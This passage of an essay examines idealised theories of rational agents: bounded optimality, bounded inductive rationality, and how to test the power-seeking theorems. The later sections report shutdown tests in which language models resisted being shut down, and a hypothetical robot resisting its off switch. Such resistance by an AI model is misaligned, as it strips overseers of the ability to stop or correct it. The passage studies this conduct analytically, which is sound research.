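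If he is right, there may be no single ideal agent for practical systems to approximate. A good way to make decisions would depend on the machine and its environment, as a good body plan depends on the animal and its habitat.

Vanessa Kosoy disagreed, and expects a clean mathematical theory of intelligence to exist. In its favour, our ancestors' brains evolved to hunt and gather, yet similar brains can do quantum physics, so their success can't depend entirely on the details of one environment. The comparison with fitness also helps Ngo's case less than it seems to. Biologists have no formula for the fitness of an elephant, but they can explain why so many species have about as many sons as daughters, using very few facts about any particular species. If daughters were scarce, each would have more offspring on average than a son, so parents who produced more daughters would have more grandchildren.

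Rohin Shah judges a theory by whether it is precise enough to build further theories on. Advice about running a company may be good when somebody applies it directly, but a long deduction from it will probably go wrong. If each of ten steps is independently 90% likely to hold in a real case, all ten hold only 35% of the time. An imprecise theory of rationality might therefore help researchers notice mistakes in a design but be too weak to support a proof that the design is safe.

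### The best program for a given machine

We can prove theorems about limited agents instead of arguing about whether unlimited agents resemble real ones. In their 1995 paper, Russell and Subramanian take the machine as given and ask which program would do best on it. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility in the environments it will face. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can run only finitely many different chess programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions, even though nobody knows which.

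In one example, a machine has three ways to make a decision. One takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine earns nothing if it has no answer by then. The 7-second method finishes in time 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second method finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second method is therefore the best choice, even though the 7-second method gives better answers. Under a theory that left out thinking time, the 7-second method would wrongly come out best.

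Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters and sorts each letter before the next arrives. When six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of neural networks, with a quick one first and slower ones after it, did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Another program, which didn't have to be designed for a particular arrival rate, ran on a machine four times as fast and beat the best program for each rate they tried.

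Bounded optimality is a more realistic standard because some program always meets it. But the designer must know how likely each environment is, how long each method takes and how good its answers are. Russell and Subramanian show how a learning procedure could estimate some of this. Their proofs cover simple mail-sorting programs that treat each letter as a separate problem, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in a larger space of programs.

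Bounded optimality is also a goal for designers, and it would be a mistake to use it as a prediction. Ngo's ideal human, who has the best possible arrangement of neurons, is close to a bounded-optimal program for the brain, but running on the same hardware as us doesn't make him any more like us. Training a neural network doesn't find the best program its chips could run either, so a theorem about that program may not apply to the trained network.

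### Learning to bet on the digits of π

Standard decision theory also assumes that an agent knows every logical and mathematical truth. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent can take a guaranteed payment of 0.6 or a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory implies that the agent should work out the digit and then choose, but the calculation may be far beyond what any computer can do. If the agent can't do better than guess the digit, taking the 0.6 seems rational.

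Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward, and it makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards must grow without limit.

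Suppose the certain payment varies from one decision to the next. One hypothesis recommends the certain payment and promises exactly that amount, so its promise is always met. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, which the digit pays on average. The agent can't keep rejecting either hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually be about as high as the larger promise. It must also earn that much on average, or its estimates would be too high. It therefore learns to take the digit when the certain payment is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above.

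The theory also covers a problem that agents who know everything can't solve. One option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew in advance it would take the first option would see that the second was worth 1 and switch. If it knew it would take the second, it would switch back, so no such agent can exist. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent gets 0 whenever it tries the second option, so it learns to take the first nearly every time.

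"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proves that computers can run the agents it describes. In its construction, hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and those that promise more reward than they deliver run out of money to bid with. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

The main drawback is that the guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent could choose absurdly in its first trillion decisions and still satisfy both requirements. This is a serious problem if a mistake can be irreversible, because a long-run average gives no weight to a single disaster. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Russell and Subramanian's agents don't have to wait for the limit but are generally hard to design. The theory also covers only the reward from the current decision, not its effects on later ones.

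### Testing an idealisation

These debates suggest some tests for a theorem with false assumptions. One is to weaken each assumption separately and check whether the conclusion still holds. Turner and Tadepalli proved that the power-seeking result still holds without optimality, but it is much more fragile in other ways. Suppose our robot obeys some fraction of requests to press its off switch, whatever its reward function, and otherwise does what is optimal. If it obeys 30% of requests, it ends up off in 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 53% of cases, averaged over the six reward functions. Any fraction above 25% reverses the majority. People deciding whether to rely on the result should therefore worry less about whether AI is optimal and more about what training adds to its goals.

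Another test is whether the mechanism in the model exists in the real system. Pfleiderer applies it to a theory by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, in which bank managers could extort more pay by threatening to stop work. In the theory, the bank's fragility prevents this, because frightened depositors would withdraw their money. In 2012 JP Morgan lost $6.2 billion on bad trades, and no such panic followed. Its chief executive could therefore have demanded that amount without causing a panic, so something other than the theory's mechanism stops him.

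We can make a similar argument from the shutdown tests on language models. If the models had kept working to serve their own goals, regardless of what the user wanted, telling them that shutdown took priority should have made little difference. In the maths test, that instruction cut even Grok 4's rate of resistance to 2%. On Turner's later reading, we could also look for the mechanism directly by examining whether a network represents outcomes, scores them and uses the scores to pick its actions.

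Another question is which observations the model rules out. Sugden notices that Akerlof counts markets that resemble his model as support for it. When other markets work well, Akerlof credits guarantees and brand names with solving the problem, so those markets seem to support the model too. Someone could treat the power-seeking theorems the same way, taking every AI that resists shutdown as confirmation and every AI that accepts it as proof that its developers overcame a tendency to resist.

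To test whether a theorem explains what agents do, researchers have to state a prediction before they see the results. For example, they could train many small agents with different goals and vary how many outcomes an agent can reach if it stays on. If counting options explains the agents' behavior, about two thirds should avoid shutdown when there are two such outcomes, and about nine tenths when there are nine. If the proportion stays the same however many outcomes there are, something else explains their behavior.
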